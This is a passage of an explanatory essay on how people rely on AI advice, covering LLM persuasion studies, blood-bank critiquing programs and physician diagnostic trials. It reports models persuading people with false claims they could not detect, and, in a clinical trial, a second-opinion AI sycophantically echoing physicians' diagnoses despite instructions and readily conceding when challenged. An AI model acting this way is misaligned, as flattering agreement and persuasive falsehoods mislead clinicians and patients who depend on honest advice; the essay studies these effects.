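Language models can also be persuasive on questions that have no right answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people who persuade in competitions or for a living. In the main experiments, members of the public rated a British policy position on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told whether their partner was a person or a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, participants moved about 8 points towards the position after talking to an elite debater and about 13 points after talking to a model.

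Much of this lead seems to come from quantity. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about a minute and a half, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the models to roughly human length and speed, their 4-point lead over debaters given extra coaching disappeared. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted ones. Persuaders who made more claims generally changed people's views more, though this correlation doesn't prove that the claims themselves did the persuading. The models used fewer intensifying words than the human persuaders, so emphatic wording doesn't explain the lead.

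False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. People's sense that a partner had lied or made things up was also almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were false (r = 0.05).

In a separate experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while one with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence.

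These results are relevant to advice at work because they show that people have trouble noticing false claims when text comes quickly, and an assistant explaining a tax rule or a diagnosis can produce text just as quickly. But the models were instructed to argue for one side, which assistants at work usually are not. The participants also had no patient or spreadsheet to check the claims against, and no decision to answer for. A shift of 13 points on a scale is not the same as accepting a wrong answer, although 48% of the people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to a model.

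The participants also didn't know that their partner was a computer, so the belief that computers are more objective than people, which Dijkstra and colleagues found in 1998, can't have had its full effect on them. People at work know that the assistant is a machine, so this belief could add to the effect seen in the study.

Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered a follow-up survey. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. According to the theory that Dijkstra applied to expert systems, views that people adopt without much thought should fade quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the models' long, rapid messages left people less time to think of objections, so they might have expected the models' effect to fade faster than the humans', but it did not. The fading is somewhat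 reassuring about political opinions, but it does not help a patient whose physician acts on a wrong diagnosis the same afternoon.

### Novices and experts

Knowledge seems to offer some protection. In the policy conversations, the models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. That difference is small and applies to the models' lead, not their total effect. The gap was much larger in the mammogram study described earlier, where inexperienced radiologists lost far more accuracy to wrong suggestions than very experienced ones did. The Theta experiment can't show whether knowledge protects people, because the team deliberately chose questions that few people could answer.

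Experts are susceptible too. In Ye and Johnson's study, explanations changed the attitudes of practising auditors. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) describes a 2003 study in which correct advice from a computer system made physicians more accurate at reading electrocardiograms, but wrong advice made them far less accurate than they were unaided.

Which group loses more also depends on how one counts. Suppose a novice and an expert are dating old photographs, and a program gives each of them 100 wrong dates. The novice accepts 80 and the expert accepts 50. Alone, the novice would have dated 30 of the photographs correctly and the expert 90. If they accept wrong dates equally often whether or not they would have been right, the novice loses 24 right answers (0.8 × 30) and the expert loses 45 (0.5 × 90). The program misleads the novice more often, but it does more damage to the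 expert's work. (The numbers are invented, and real experts probably resist most when they are sure of their own answer, which would narrow the gap.)

### How much of the persuasiveness is new

People accepted wrong advice from machines long before the machines could write well. About half of Dijkstra's participants never disagreed with an expert system that was wrong, so the direction of the effect, toward accepting wrong advice, carries over to language-model assistants. *Credibility and Computing Technology* notes that people have held computers in high regard for most of computing history, and that films and books often portray them as infallible. It also warns that wrong information undermines this trust, often permanently. But users lose trust this way only if they find out that the information was wrong, and participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues often did not.

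It is harder to tell how much fluent explanations add. Explanations raised agreement with Theta's wrong answers by almost 5 points, a small increase on the 78% who agreed with a bare sentence. But that sentence was already fluent, so the comparison measures the effect of giving reasons, not of writing well. An experiment on fluency would need to give some people wrong advice as a list of rules and others the same advice as polished prose, then count how many in each group accept it. The 36 people who always agreed in 1999 can't serve as a baseline for Theta, because the tasks were different and many people would have got Theta's questions wrong without help.

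The clearest change since expert systems is that arguments have become much easier to produce. The builders of an expert system had to write its justifications in advance, for one narrow field. A language-model assistant can produce hundreds of words of reasons in seconds, on almost any subject and for either side of a question. People who judge advice by the number of points in its favour are therefore easier to mislead now, even if they read as carefully as people did in the 1990s. This adds to the old cause of belief in wrong advice, which remains.

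Explanations were a sensible remedy when users were rejecting good advice, and they still work for that purpose. Nothing in the Theta experiment suggests that they also protect people from bad advice. Real sources offer some protection, particularly when people open them. Shorter answers might help too, since restricting the length and speed of the models' answers made the models about 4 points less persuasive in the policy conversations. But people who talked to the restricted models also felt they had learned less, and shorter answers at work might lead people to reject more good advice as well as bad.

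## Letting the program criticise: blood-bank technologists and clinicians who ask for a second opinion

Even when a program gives explanations and sources, it answers first and the person then decides whether to believe it. In critiquing, which Woods and the flight-planning researchers had both suggested, the program comments on the person's work instead. The best older evidence on critiquing comes from blood banks. In the 1990s, a team at Ohio State University compared technologists whose program did part of their work with technologists whose program criticised their work. The team then compared criticism with no help.

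### How a technologist identifies an antibody

Red blood cells carry surface molecules called antigens, which vary from person to person. After a transfusion or pregnancy, someone may make antibodies against antigens that their own cells lack. If they later receive blood with one of those antigens, the antibodies can destroy the transfused cells. A technologist therefore has to identify a patient's antibodies before the hospital chooses the blood. In *Computers to aid blood typing*, Philip Smith, one of the Ohio State researchers, put the number of possible antibodies at more than 400, although fewer than one person in ten has an unusual one.

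The technologist mixes the patient's serum, the liquid that contains the antibodies, with a panel of test cells that have known antigens. A reaction means the patient has an antibody against something on that cell. If a cell does not react, the patient probably has no antibody against any antigen it carries, so the technologist can rule those antigens out. Lecture slides from ARUP, a clinical laboratory in Utah, describe this as going to the first cell that did not react, excluding what it carries, and moving on to the next. A small invented panel shows how this works.

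| Test cell | Carries K | Carries E | Carries Jka | Reacts with the patient's serum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Cell 2 did not react, so the technologist crosses off E. Cell 3 did not react either, which eliminates Jka. Only K is left, and it is on both cells that reacted and neither of the others. The patient probably has an antibody against K and needs blood without K.

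Real panels have more cells and far more antigens, and the procedure has exceptions. NSCC's *Antibody Identification (Matching or Exclusion)*, a chapter from a Canadian college textbook, tells students not to exclude certain rare antibodies routinely unless something points to them, and to test extra cells if necessary. The many possible mistakes include reading along the wrong row, or stopping at the first antibody that fits and missing a second one.

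### Doing the subtasks or criticising them

*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology*, by Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, reports the team's pilot study with 32 certified medical technologists. The journal posted the paper online in 2020, but the work dates from the 1990s. The study compared two designs. In one, the computer completed subtasks when the technologist asked. In the other, technologists did the whole analysis themselves while the computer monitored and criticised their work. The first design led to 29% more errors.

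This result is striking because the first design automated only part of the task. The technologist decided when to ask for help and still had to reach the conclusion. But handing over even a routine step can do harm, because a person who crosses off antigens by hand has to look at each row and may notice something odd about the reactions. The pilots who drew their own routes noticed the storm in much the same way.

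The figure compares two designs, so it doesn't show which of them changed people's performance. Suppose the technologists made 129 errors when the computer completed subtasks and 100 when it criticised their work. If they would have made 129 errors with no computer, completing subtasks did no harm and critiquing prevented about a fifth of the errors. If they would have made 100, critiquing made no difference and completing subtasks caused the 29 extra errors.

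A second experiment compared technologists who used a critiquing program with technologists who had no decision support. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) reported that those with the program misdiagnosed far fewer of the four test cases (p < 0.000005). In the team's full account, published in 1999, critiquing eliminated misdiagnosis in three of the four.

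The program's knowledge did not fully cover the remaining case. Technologists who used the program tended to do better on it than those without it, although a brittle program might be expected to do harm there. Guerlain and colleagues called this difference a "trend", which usually means that it was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. This is weak evidence that critiquing helps in such cases, and it comes from only one case, though it is encouraging that the result did not go the other way. The comparison group had no computer, so the team would have had to test both designs on the same case to show that critiquing copes with brittleness better than automation does.

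### A critique, one step at a time

Suppose the technologist marks the invented panel on a screen while the program critiques her work. She starts with cell 2 and crosses off E, then reads along the wrong row and crosses off K too. The program checks each mark against the rule that an antigen can be crossed off only if it is on a cell that did not react. Cell 2 doesn't carry K, so the program immediately displays a comment that this cell can't exclude it. She looks at the row again, restores K and goes on to cell 3.

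The program could detect that the step was invalid without identifying the patient's antibody. A program can therefore critique someone's work on some cases it couldn't solve alone, because detecting mistakes can require much less knowledge than working out every answer.

Suppose the patient also has an antibody against E that is too weak to react visibly with cell 2. The rule about cells that did not react would then wrongly exclude E. If the computer does the crossing off, the technologist receives a panel with E already crossed off and has little reason to question it. If she does the work herself, she may notice that all the reactions are faint and keep E as a possibility. The program might then display a warning that cell 2 excludes E, but she knows which row and rule the warning refers to and can see why the rule doesn't apply.

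Guerlain and colleagues explained their result in roughly this way. The computer can check the person's reasoning for errors, and the person, who is already doing the task, has a basis for judging the computer's reasoning. This is plausible, but it depends on the technologist knowing about weak antibodies. A beginner who doesn't might simply accept the program's objection.

Critiquing therefore requires a correct procedure, or at least rules that distinguish good steps from bad ones, and a user who can already do the task. The comments have to arrive during the work. If the technologist learns about K only after she has settled on another antibody, she has to undo everything that followed from the slip, and she may want to defend her conclusion. The program also needs access to her steps, which is easy when she marks a panel on a screen but much harder when she does most of the reasoning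 in her head.

A language-model assistant meets these conditions unevenly. It can comment on almost any kind of work without anyone writing the rules first. But its objections may not come from a rule the user can inspect, and it has only the information the user gives it. People often paste in a finished draft and ask what is wrong with it, when the most useful time for comments may have passed.

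### Before or after the clinician's own answer

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a language model that gave clinicians both its own diagnosis and a critique of theirs. The participants were 70 US-licensed physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. They had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. For each case, they had to give three possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, choose a final diagnosis, and propose up to three next steps.

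The team built the system by giving detailed instructions to GPT-4 and ran the sessions between December 2024 and January 2025. They randomly assigned groups of physicians to one of two arrangements:

- **AI first:** The physician pasted in the case and saw the AI's analysis before answering.
- **AI second:** The physician answered with conventional resources such as Google and PubMed, then pasted in the case and the answers, saw the AI's analysis, and could revise.

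In both arrangements, the AI was also supposed to offer a table comparing the two sets of diagnoses, with points for and against each. Physicians could then discuss the case with it.

Physicians who saw the AI first scored 85% on average, and those who saw it second scored 82%. The score without AI, 75%, comes from the second group's initial answers, so that group's gain of about 7 points includes anything they would have gained from looking at their answers again. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's average.

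Physicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 3 points higher overall than those who answered first, but the difference was not statistically detectable (95% confidence interval from about 8 points higher to about 2 points lower). Everett and colleagues caution that their trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. Even so, the interval makes it unlikely that answering first gave these physicians much of an advantage.

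The final diagnosis and next steps account for only 4 of the 19 points for each case, and the rest are for the list of possible diagnoses and the evidence. On those 4 points, physicians who saw the AI first did 8.9 percentage points better (p = 0.026), a difference that would matter to a patient but doesn't show in the overall score. This is the opposite of what we would expect if early advice generally made physicians think worse, but it needs confirmation because it is one of several comparisons in a trial that the team describes as exploratory.

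Physicians also took a little longer when they answered before the AI did, averaging 688 seconds per case compared with 631 when the AI came first, though this difference could be due to chance. When the team excluded six physicians who hadn't followed the procedure for a second opinion, the gap grew to 92 seconds and was statistically significant.

### Why a second opinion is a different arrangement

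These results do not refute the blood-bank studies, which tested a different comparison. Guerlain and colleagues compared a computer that completed subtasks with one that only criticised. Everett and colleagues varied when physicians saw a complete answer, and both groups could also see a critique. Physicians who received a second opinion could replace their diagnosis with the AI's without considering what was wrong with their own reasoning.

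The critiques also came after the physicians had finished their initial answers, and there was no standard procedure to check those answers against. Every technologist learns the rule that a cell without a reaction rules out an antigen. For most parts of a diagnostic case, the graders had no fixed list of correct answers and used their own judgement. A physician can't check an AI's comment that a symptom fits one disease better than another by looking along a row, as a technologist can when ruling out an antigen.

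In 10% of cases in which the AI came second, it omitted the table with its comments, so there was no critique. Of the 43 physicians in that group, 14 submitted the required material to the AI but discussed nothing further with it. All 14 still changed some of their answers after reading its analysis, so they apparently used it more for corrections than for debate.

Showing the AI first may also have done well because this AI averaged 12 points more than the physicians did alone. Early advice is harmful mainly when it is wrong, so physicians who stuck too closely to the AI's answers would often have gained from doing so. The averages can't show whether seeing the AI first also made its mistakes harder to notice. One order could score better overall even if it led to worse decisions in every case the AI got wrong.

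### A critic that agrees too readily

A language model that sees a user's answer before giving a second opinion can be influenced by it, a problem AIDA did not have. Everett and colleagues examined this in 58 cases, half from each group. When the AI had already seen the physician's answers, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it had not. The figures for next steps were 52% and 24%. The physician's answers sometimes influenced the AI even when the team had explicitly told it to ignore them.

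This analysis was unplanned and covered only 29 cases per group, but the first gap is large, at about 14 cases against 1. The team links it to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with users. One suspected cause is training that rewards answers people like, since people tend to like agreement.

A little arithmetic shows why this undermines a second opinion. You are trying to decide whether an old bowl is porcelain or stoneware, and you are right about such things 70% of the time. A friend who is right 80% of the time reaches the same conclusion independently. You are now right with a probability of about 90%, because the two of you would both be right 56% of the time (0.7 × 0.8) and both wrong only 6% of the time (0.3 × 0.2). If your friend just repeats whatever you say, their agreement tells you nothing, and the probability is still 70%. (These numbers are invented.)

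You can't tell from the answer alone which of the two kinds of agreement you are getting. In the trial, 97% of the physicians who received a second opinion said seeing the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. Some of that confidence was probably justified, because their scores improved, but some may have come from agreement that the physicians had themselves supplied.

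A program like AIDA can make mistakes, but it doesn't soften its criticism when a technologist seems sure. If the rule forbids crossing off K, the program flags that step no matter who took it. This advantage of fixed rules is easy to overlook because a language model can comment on so much more.

### When the critique is wrong

A critic can miss an error, or it can object to something correct, and the person may then abandon good work. Everett and colleagues reported that after physicians saw the AI's second opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, or about 8% of the total. The increases were also larger, and in total physicians gained 102 points and lost 13.

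On average, the gains outweigh the losses, as in the dermatology study described earlier, in which physicians corrected many more answers than they spoiled. But the totals don't show whether the AI's comments were wrong in those 12 cases or the physicians misapplied good ones. They also count all points equally, although one lost point might delay an urgent treatment. *AI Consilium* (2026), which presents a benchmark for second opinions from language models, argues that a safety evaluation should account for both errors in the advice and plausible advice that misleads a physician.

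Whether a fallible critic helps depends a lot on how good the user is. Imagine a program that checks recipe translations. It spots 80% of wrong lines, which the translator corrects. It also objects to 10% of right lines, and the translator accepts a quarter of those objections. Two translators each work on 100 lines.

| | Beginner | Expert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors before the critique | 20 | 2 |
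| Errors corrected | 16 | 1.6 |
| Right lines spoiled | 2 | 2.5 |
| Errors after the critique | 6 | 2.9 |

The same program removes most of the beginner's errors and leaves the expert slightly worse off. The expert benefits only if they recognise bad objections better than the beginner does, or if the critic raises fewer of them. The numbers are invented, and the beginner would probably give in more often in practice. This qualifies the rule that critiquing suits people who can already do the task, because the people best placed to judge the comments also make the fewest errors for the comments to catch.

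Some bad comments are easy to dismiss because the case contradicts them. One physician in the trial, who had seen the AI's analysis first, noticed that it described a patient as having a fever. The case gave a temperature of 99.6°F (about 37.6°C), below the usual threshold of 100.4°F. When the physician pointed this out, the AI immediately agreed. If the physician had been wrong, the AI could have agreed just as readily and dropped a useful objection.

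Code should be a good subject for critiques, because a programmer can often run it to check an objection. But the few engineers in the Trio trial who asked their assistant to check or debug their code let it solve the problem, and they had the lowest quiz scores. If a critic also supplies the correction, the user can slip back into the passive role that critiquing was supposed to prevent. AIDA's users couldn't do this in the same way, because a technologist told that K can't be excluded still has to finish the panel.

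### Measures that make people think

A less ambitious remedy keeps the assistant's answer but makes people pause over it. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely*, tested three such measures with 400 adults in the United States. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The team set the advice to be right about half the time on the LSAT questions.

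One group saw the unmodified advice. A second also saw a disclaimer reminding them to verify the information. A third saw words highlighted in red or pink if the model had assigned them a low probability. The last group saw the reasoning without the final answer, so they had to work out the model's recommendation.

The team looked only at cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. They divided the rate at which participants accepted right advice by the rate at which they accepted wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means participants accepted both equally often, and higher is better. With plain advice, participants accepted 66% of right advice and 56% of wrong advice, a ratio of about 1.17.

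| LSAT questions | Plain advice | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Hidden answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted right advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 44% | 56% | 62% | 63% |
| Ratio | 1.17 | 1.62 | 1.35 | 1.54 |

Highlighting and hiding the answer both made people significantly more likely to reject wrong advice. People also seemed to accept less of the right advice, although those decreases could be due to chance. Neither measure significantly improved the ratio, so there is no clear evidence that they helped people tell good advice from bad. They mostly seem to have made people more reluctant to take any advice.

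Whether this reluctance is worthwhile depends on how often the assistant is right. If it is right in half of all disagreements, people with highlighting make the right decision about the advice 57% of the time, compared with 55% for people with plain advice. If it is right in 90% of them, the figures are 53% and 64%. Highlighting would then cost far more good advice than the bad advice it stopped. (This takes the rates in the table at face value and assumes that people would behave the same way with a better assistant.)

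Only the disclaimer produced a significantly better ratio (p = 0.04), and only on the LSAT questions. It is a little surprising that a sentence of boilerplate worked better than measures designed to make people engage with the reasoning. Bo and colleagues suggest that it added just enough friction to interrupt a habit. The result could also be due to chance. With three measures and two tasks, at least one comparison would reach significance about a quarter of the time even if nothing worked (1 − 0.95⁶ = 26%, treating the six comparisons as independent). The team also warns that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer they see every day.

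The jars allowed a finer measurement of how far people moved. The weight of advice is the change in a person's estimate divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 300 chickpeas, sees advice of 500 and changes their answer to 400 has a weight of 0.5. When even a slight move counted as reliance, people given plain advice relied on 85% of bad advice and 91% of good advice. Hiding the final number reduced these figures to 57% and 67%. People rejected a lot of good advice this way, possibly because they didn't want to do the last calculation. None of the measures significantly improved the ratio.

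Across all groups, people's confidence in their LSAT answers rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one. This is a problem for any remedy that relies on people asking for help when they feel unsure.

All four groups answered alone before they saw any advice, which is itself a way to make people think first. The experiment therefore tested what the other measures add to answering first, and can't show how much answering first helps. Even after answering alone, people who saw plain advice still accepted more than half of the wrong answers they disagreed with. The participants were crowdworkers earning a bonus of at most 26 cents on questions they usually got wrong, so technologists or physicians might well do better.

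### The finding and the remedy

Critiquing was based on the finding that technologists made more errors when a program did parts of their work than when it criticised their work. The newer experiments don't test whether this holds for language-model assistants. Everett and colleagues found no overall benefit from having physicians answer first, but both of their groups received the AI's complete answer. The 29% difference between the two blood-bank designs can't serve as an estimate for modern assistants, because it depends on how many errors people make with each design and on how good the automation is.

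The cause probably carries over to some tasks. People who do each step themselves have to look at the evidence, which should help them notice when a program's advice doesn't fit it. But the physicians in the clinical trial may have improved simply because the AI scored higher than they did and they adopted some of its advice. People can benefit in this way without getting better at judging the advice.

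Critiquing is most promising as a remedy when the work, like an antibody panel, follows steps that both the person and the program can check, as in reconciling accounts or calculating a dose. For open-ended work, such as a diagnosis or a strategy, the evidence supports a second opinion as a useful source of information, but not as a reliable way to make people think for themselves. An experiment on critiquing itself would have the assistant comment on each step, sometimes wrongly, without revealing its own answer. It would compare this with giving people a complete answer and with giving them no assistance.

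To reduce the problem of agreement, a physician could have the assistant analyse the case before it sees the physician's diagnosis, and only then ask for a critique. Telling the assistant to ignore the diagnosis is a poor substitute, because the model in the trial didn't always follow that instruction. The physician should still write down an answer before reading the analysis, so that neither answer influences the other. If the two then disagree, that is a good reason to look at the evidence again.

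## When the assistant is more accurate than its user: physicians with diagnostic programs, 1999 and since 2024

Having physicians write down an answer before they see the machine's is worthwhile if their own judgement adds something. Critiquing and several other older remedies also assume that it does. That assumption was easier to defend before language models began to outscore physicians on written cases. When the machine is usually right and the physician is often wrong, rejecting good advice can do more harm than accepting bad advice.

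### What ILIAD and QMR added

In the 1990s, physicians could buy expert systems that suggested diagnoses across internal medicine. The user entered a patient's symptoms and test results, and the program returned a ranked list of diseases. ILIAD covered 920 diseases and gave each one a probability. QMR (Quick Medical Reference) covered 623 and rated the links between findings and diseases on five-point scales.

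Most earlier studies had measured the accuracy of diagnostic programs without a physician using them. Friedman, Elstein and Wolf (1999), in *Enhancement of clinicians' diagnostic reasoning by computer-based consultation*, tested 216 people at three universities: 72 faculty physicians, 72 senior residents and 72 fourth-year medical students. Each worked on 9 of 36 difficult cases based on real patients. They listed possible diagnoses on their own, then used one of two programs and made a second list.

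The right diagnosis was on 39.5% of the first lists and 45.4% of the second, a net gain of 115 diagnoses. People gained the right diagnosis in 232 cases and lost it in 117, which was about 15% of the right diagnoses they had started with. That is a high rate of loss, because they were making lists and could presumably have added the program's suggestions while keeping their own.

The experiment had no group that reconsidered its answers without a program, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. Students gained more than residents and faculty did. The effect was about twice as large with QMR (d = 0.45) as with ILIAD (d = 0.20).

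QMR grew out of an older program, INTERNIST-1, whose developers had changed their minds about what such a program was for. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that early developers' overambitious model of diagnostic support had contributed to physicians' reluctance to adopt their programs. In the oracle model, the physician supplies the facts and waits for a diagnosis. According to *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, Miller and Masarie wanted a much more interactive, user-controlled approach. For example, a physician could ask QMR to compare two diseases that were hard to tell apart.

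QMR's better result is consistent with their view but doesn't confirm it, because the two programs also differed in their knowledge bases, how they ranked diseases, and who used them.

### GPT-4 on cases from the 1990s

A chatbot gives its user even more control than QMR did, so it should have suited this approach well. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot with 50 American physicians in late 2023. All of them could use conventional resources such as Google and medical reference works, and half could also use ChatGPT with GPT-4. They had an hour for up to six cases.

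The cases came from a set of 105 that ten expert clinicians wrote to test ILIAD, QMR and two other programs, as described in *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems*. The cases had never been published, so they should not have been in GPT-4's training data. The team modernised the laboratory results and replaced a few telltale medical terms with plain descriptions, such as "purple, red, lacy rash".

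Graders scored the physicians' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. The team also gave the cases to GPT-4 directly, and its median score was 92%.

The estimated benefit of access to GPT-4 was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. This is consistent with a moderate benefit, but not with one close to GPT-4's own estimated lead of 16 points over the physicians without access. That lead is also uncertain, with an interval from 2 to 30 points, because it comes from three attempts at each of six cases.

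Some of the physicians may never have seen an answer as good as the one GPT-4 gave the researchers. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, whereas the physicians had no training in writing prompts and used GPT-4 however they liked. Physicians, like patients who leave out a crucial fact, can get less from a model than it is able to provide. We therefore can't conclude from the scores that the physicians saw excellent answers and ignored them.

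### Later trials that narrowed the gap

Physicians gained more from AI in the trial by Everett and colleagues, described in the previous section, than in the 2024 trial. Both trials used the same six cases and scoring, but Everett and colleagues had a customised GPT-4 analyse each case in full. A better model is unlikely to explain the difference, because GPT-4 alone had a median score of 89.5%, slightly below its 92% in the 2024 trial. The new arrangement may have helped by ensuring that the model received the whole case and the physician saw a complete answer. But these physicians were also more experienced with AI, with about 39% using it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the earlier trial. To separate these explanations, a trial would have to randomly assign physicians to an ordinary chatbot or to the new arrangement.

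*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, GPT-5, on complex kidney cases. Its 97 participants, mostly board-certified physicians, could name up to three diagnoses per case. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw a prepared suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answers. The correct diagnosis appeared in 57.5% of the AI group's final answers and 37.2% of the other group's answers. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

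Dividing the physicians' gain by the machine's lead over unaided physicians gives the share of the gap that each arrangement closed.

| | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues, ordinary chatbot | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
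| Bentegeac and colleagues, AI answers second | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the first uses medians, the others use averages or percentages of correct answers, and the kidney trial gave its unaided group no reference works. Even so, the ordinary chatbot stands out as the least useful arrangement, although it gave the physician the most control.

Training might also help physicians benefit from a chatbot. Qazi led another trial, announced by LUMS, his university in Pakistan, in which physicians had taken a course on AI. They scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one, according to Bentegeac and colleagues. This difference measures how much the model helped trained physicians. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which appears to describe the same trial, reports that all 60 participants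 were licensed physicians who had received training. Measuring the effect of the course would require a group that had the model but had not taken the course.

Physicians do seem able to get some benefit without training, though. *Impact of LLM Assistance on Physician Decision-Making* reports a trial with 249 physicians in Indonesia, Kenya and the Netherlands, in which access to GPT-4o improved performance on written cases. The 2024 finding that access brought little or no gain is therefore a poor guide to how much physicians benefit from assistants now.

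### Good advice that physicians did not use

The kidney trial shows under-reliance more clearly because it recorded physicians' answers before and after they saw GPT-5's suggestion. In 178 cases, the physician's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right. Physicians corrected their answer in 85 of these and stayed wrong in 93. It is surprising that they left out GPT-5's diagnosis more than half the time, since they could have listed it third without giving up their own favourite.

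The physicians lost only one right answer after seeing a wrong suggestion. The trial reports this as one in 69, but the 69 appear to be all the answers that were right at the start, including those with which GPT-5 agreed. The share of right answers that physicians abandoned when GPT-5 was wrong could therefore be much higher than 1.5%. The list also had three places, which made it easy to keep a right answer while adding a wrong one. Still, the physicians missed 93 corrections and lost only one right answer, so missed corrections were almost certainly the larger problem.

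A study of treatment plans supports the same conclusion. The expanded version of *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from April 2026 with 101 American generalist physicians. The physicians wrote plans for real questions that colleagues had sent to specialists. They could use no AI for some cases, GPT-5.4 for others, and any resource they wanted for the rest. Plans scored higher if they included the right actions and left out inappropriate ones, and serious errors counted more.

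Physicians did better when they could use AI, but their plans still scored lower than those of many AI systems working alone. Some barely used the assistant. When physicians used it, they sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and more messages were not associated with better plans. In the transcripts, GPT-5.4 had often recommended something appropriate that the physician then left out of the plan.

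Wu and colleagues also calculated that if physicians had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than either the physicians' own plans or GPT-5.4's advice in those conversations. So the physicians' plans and the model's advice each included something useful that the other lacked.

This is encouraging evidence that a person and a machine could do better together than either does alone, but whether they do depends on the task. A treatment plan can include both a blood test the physician thought of and a referral GPT-5.4 suggested, but a final diagnosis usually can't combine two answers, so somebody has to choose. The specialists who rated the actions also considered only medical harm, not expense, so a long plan looks better in their ratings than it might to whoever pays for the tests.

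### Why a better assistant changes which mistake costs more

Imagine a bookseller who asks an assistant which edition each second-hand book belongs to. There is one right answer per book. Four numbers determine how often the two of them get it right:

- p is the chance that the assistant's advice is right.
- a is the chance that the bookseller accepts right advice.
- b is the chance that she accepts wrong advice.
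- u is the chance that she finds the right edition herself after rejecting wrong advice.

They can reach the right answer in two ways. The assistant can be right and the bookseller accept its advice, which happens with probability pa. Or the assistant can be wrong and the bookseller reject its advice and find the answer, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − b)u. If she rejects right advice, whatever she chooses instead is wrong. So:

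joint accuracy = pa + (1 − p)(1 − b)u

Suppose a physician switches from an assistant that is right 70% of the time to one that is right 95% of the time. She still accepts 90% of the correct advice she gets. But because the new assistant is rarely wrong, she checks its advice less carefully and accepts 80% of the wrong advice instead of 40%.

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
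| Assistant's accuracy (p) | 70% | 95% |
| Right advice accepted (a) | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted (b) | 40% | 80% |
| Her success after rejecting wrong advice (u) | 60% | 60% |
| Joint accuracy | 73.8% | 86.1% |
| Points lost by accepting wrong advice | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Points lost by rejecting right advice | 7.0 | 9.5 |

The third row from the bottom shows that she adds 3.8 points to the first assistant's accuracy and subtracts 8.9 points from the second's. She loses (1 − p)bu by accepting wrong advice, which is the share of right answers she would have found by rejecting it, and p(1 − a) by rejecting right advice. These losses are about equal with the first assistant. With the second, she loses four times as much by rejecting right advice as by accepting wrong advice, even though she is twice as likely to accept wrong advice as she was with the first.

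She would gain more from accepting more of the second assistant's right advice than from rejecting more of its wrong advice. If she accepted 99% of its right advice instead of 90%, joint accuracy would rise to about 94.7%, even if she still accepted wrong advice as often as before. If she instead rejected all of its wrong advice and changed nothing else, joint accuracy would rise only to 88.5%, still well below the assistant's 95%.

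As in the laundry example, the pair beats the assistant alone only when the user corrects more answers than she spoils, which here means that (1 − p)(1 − b)u is greater than p(1 − a). If she would be right about 60% of books by herself, whether or not the assistant was right about them, she and the first assistant do better together than either would alone. She and the second do better than she would alone, but worse than the assistant would alone. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, the pair could beat the assistant only if she rejected no more than about 3% of its right advice, even if she caught every error.

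The formula uses fixed values for a, b and u, but they vary from book to book. An expert on Victorian novels may be right to overrule the assistant about Dickens but wrong to overrule it about cookery books. Her overall rates would not show this difference, so the formula is less useful for deciding what to do with a particular book than for showing which mistake does more harm.

### The case against keeping the user at work

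These results challenge the older advice to keep users involved in solving the problem. If physicians do worse with a model than the model does alone, involving them lowers the average score. Making them work harder before they see the model's advice might only give them more reasons to defend a wrong answer.

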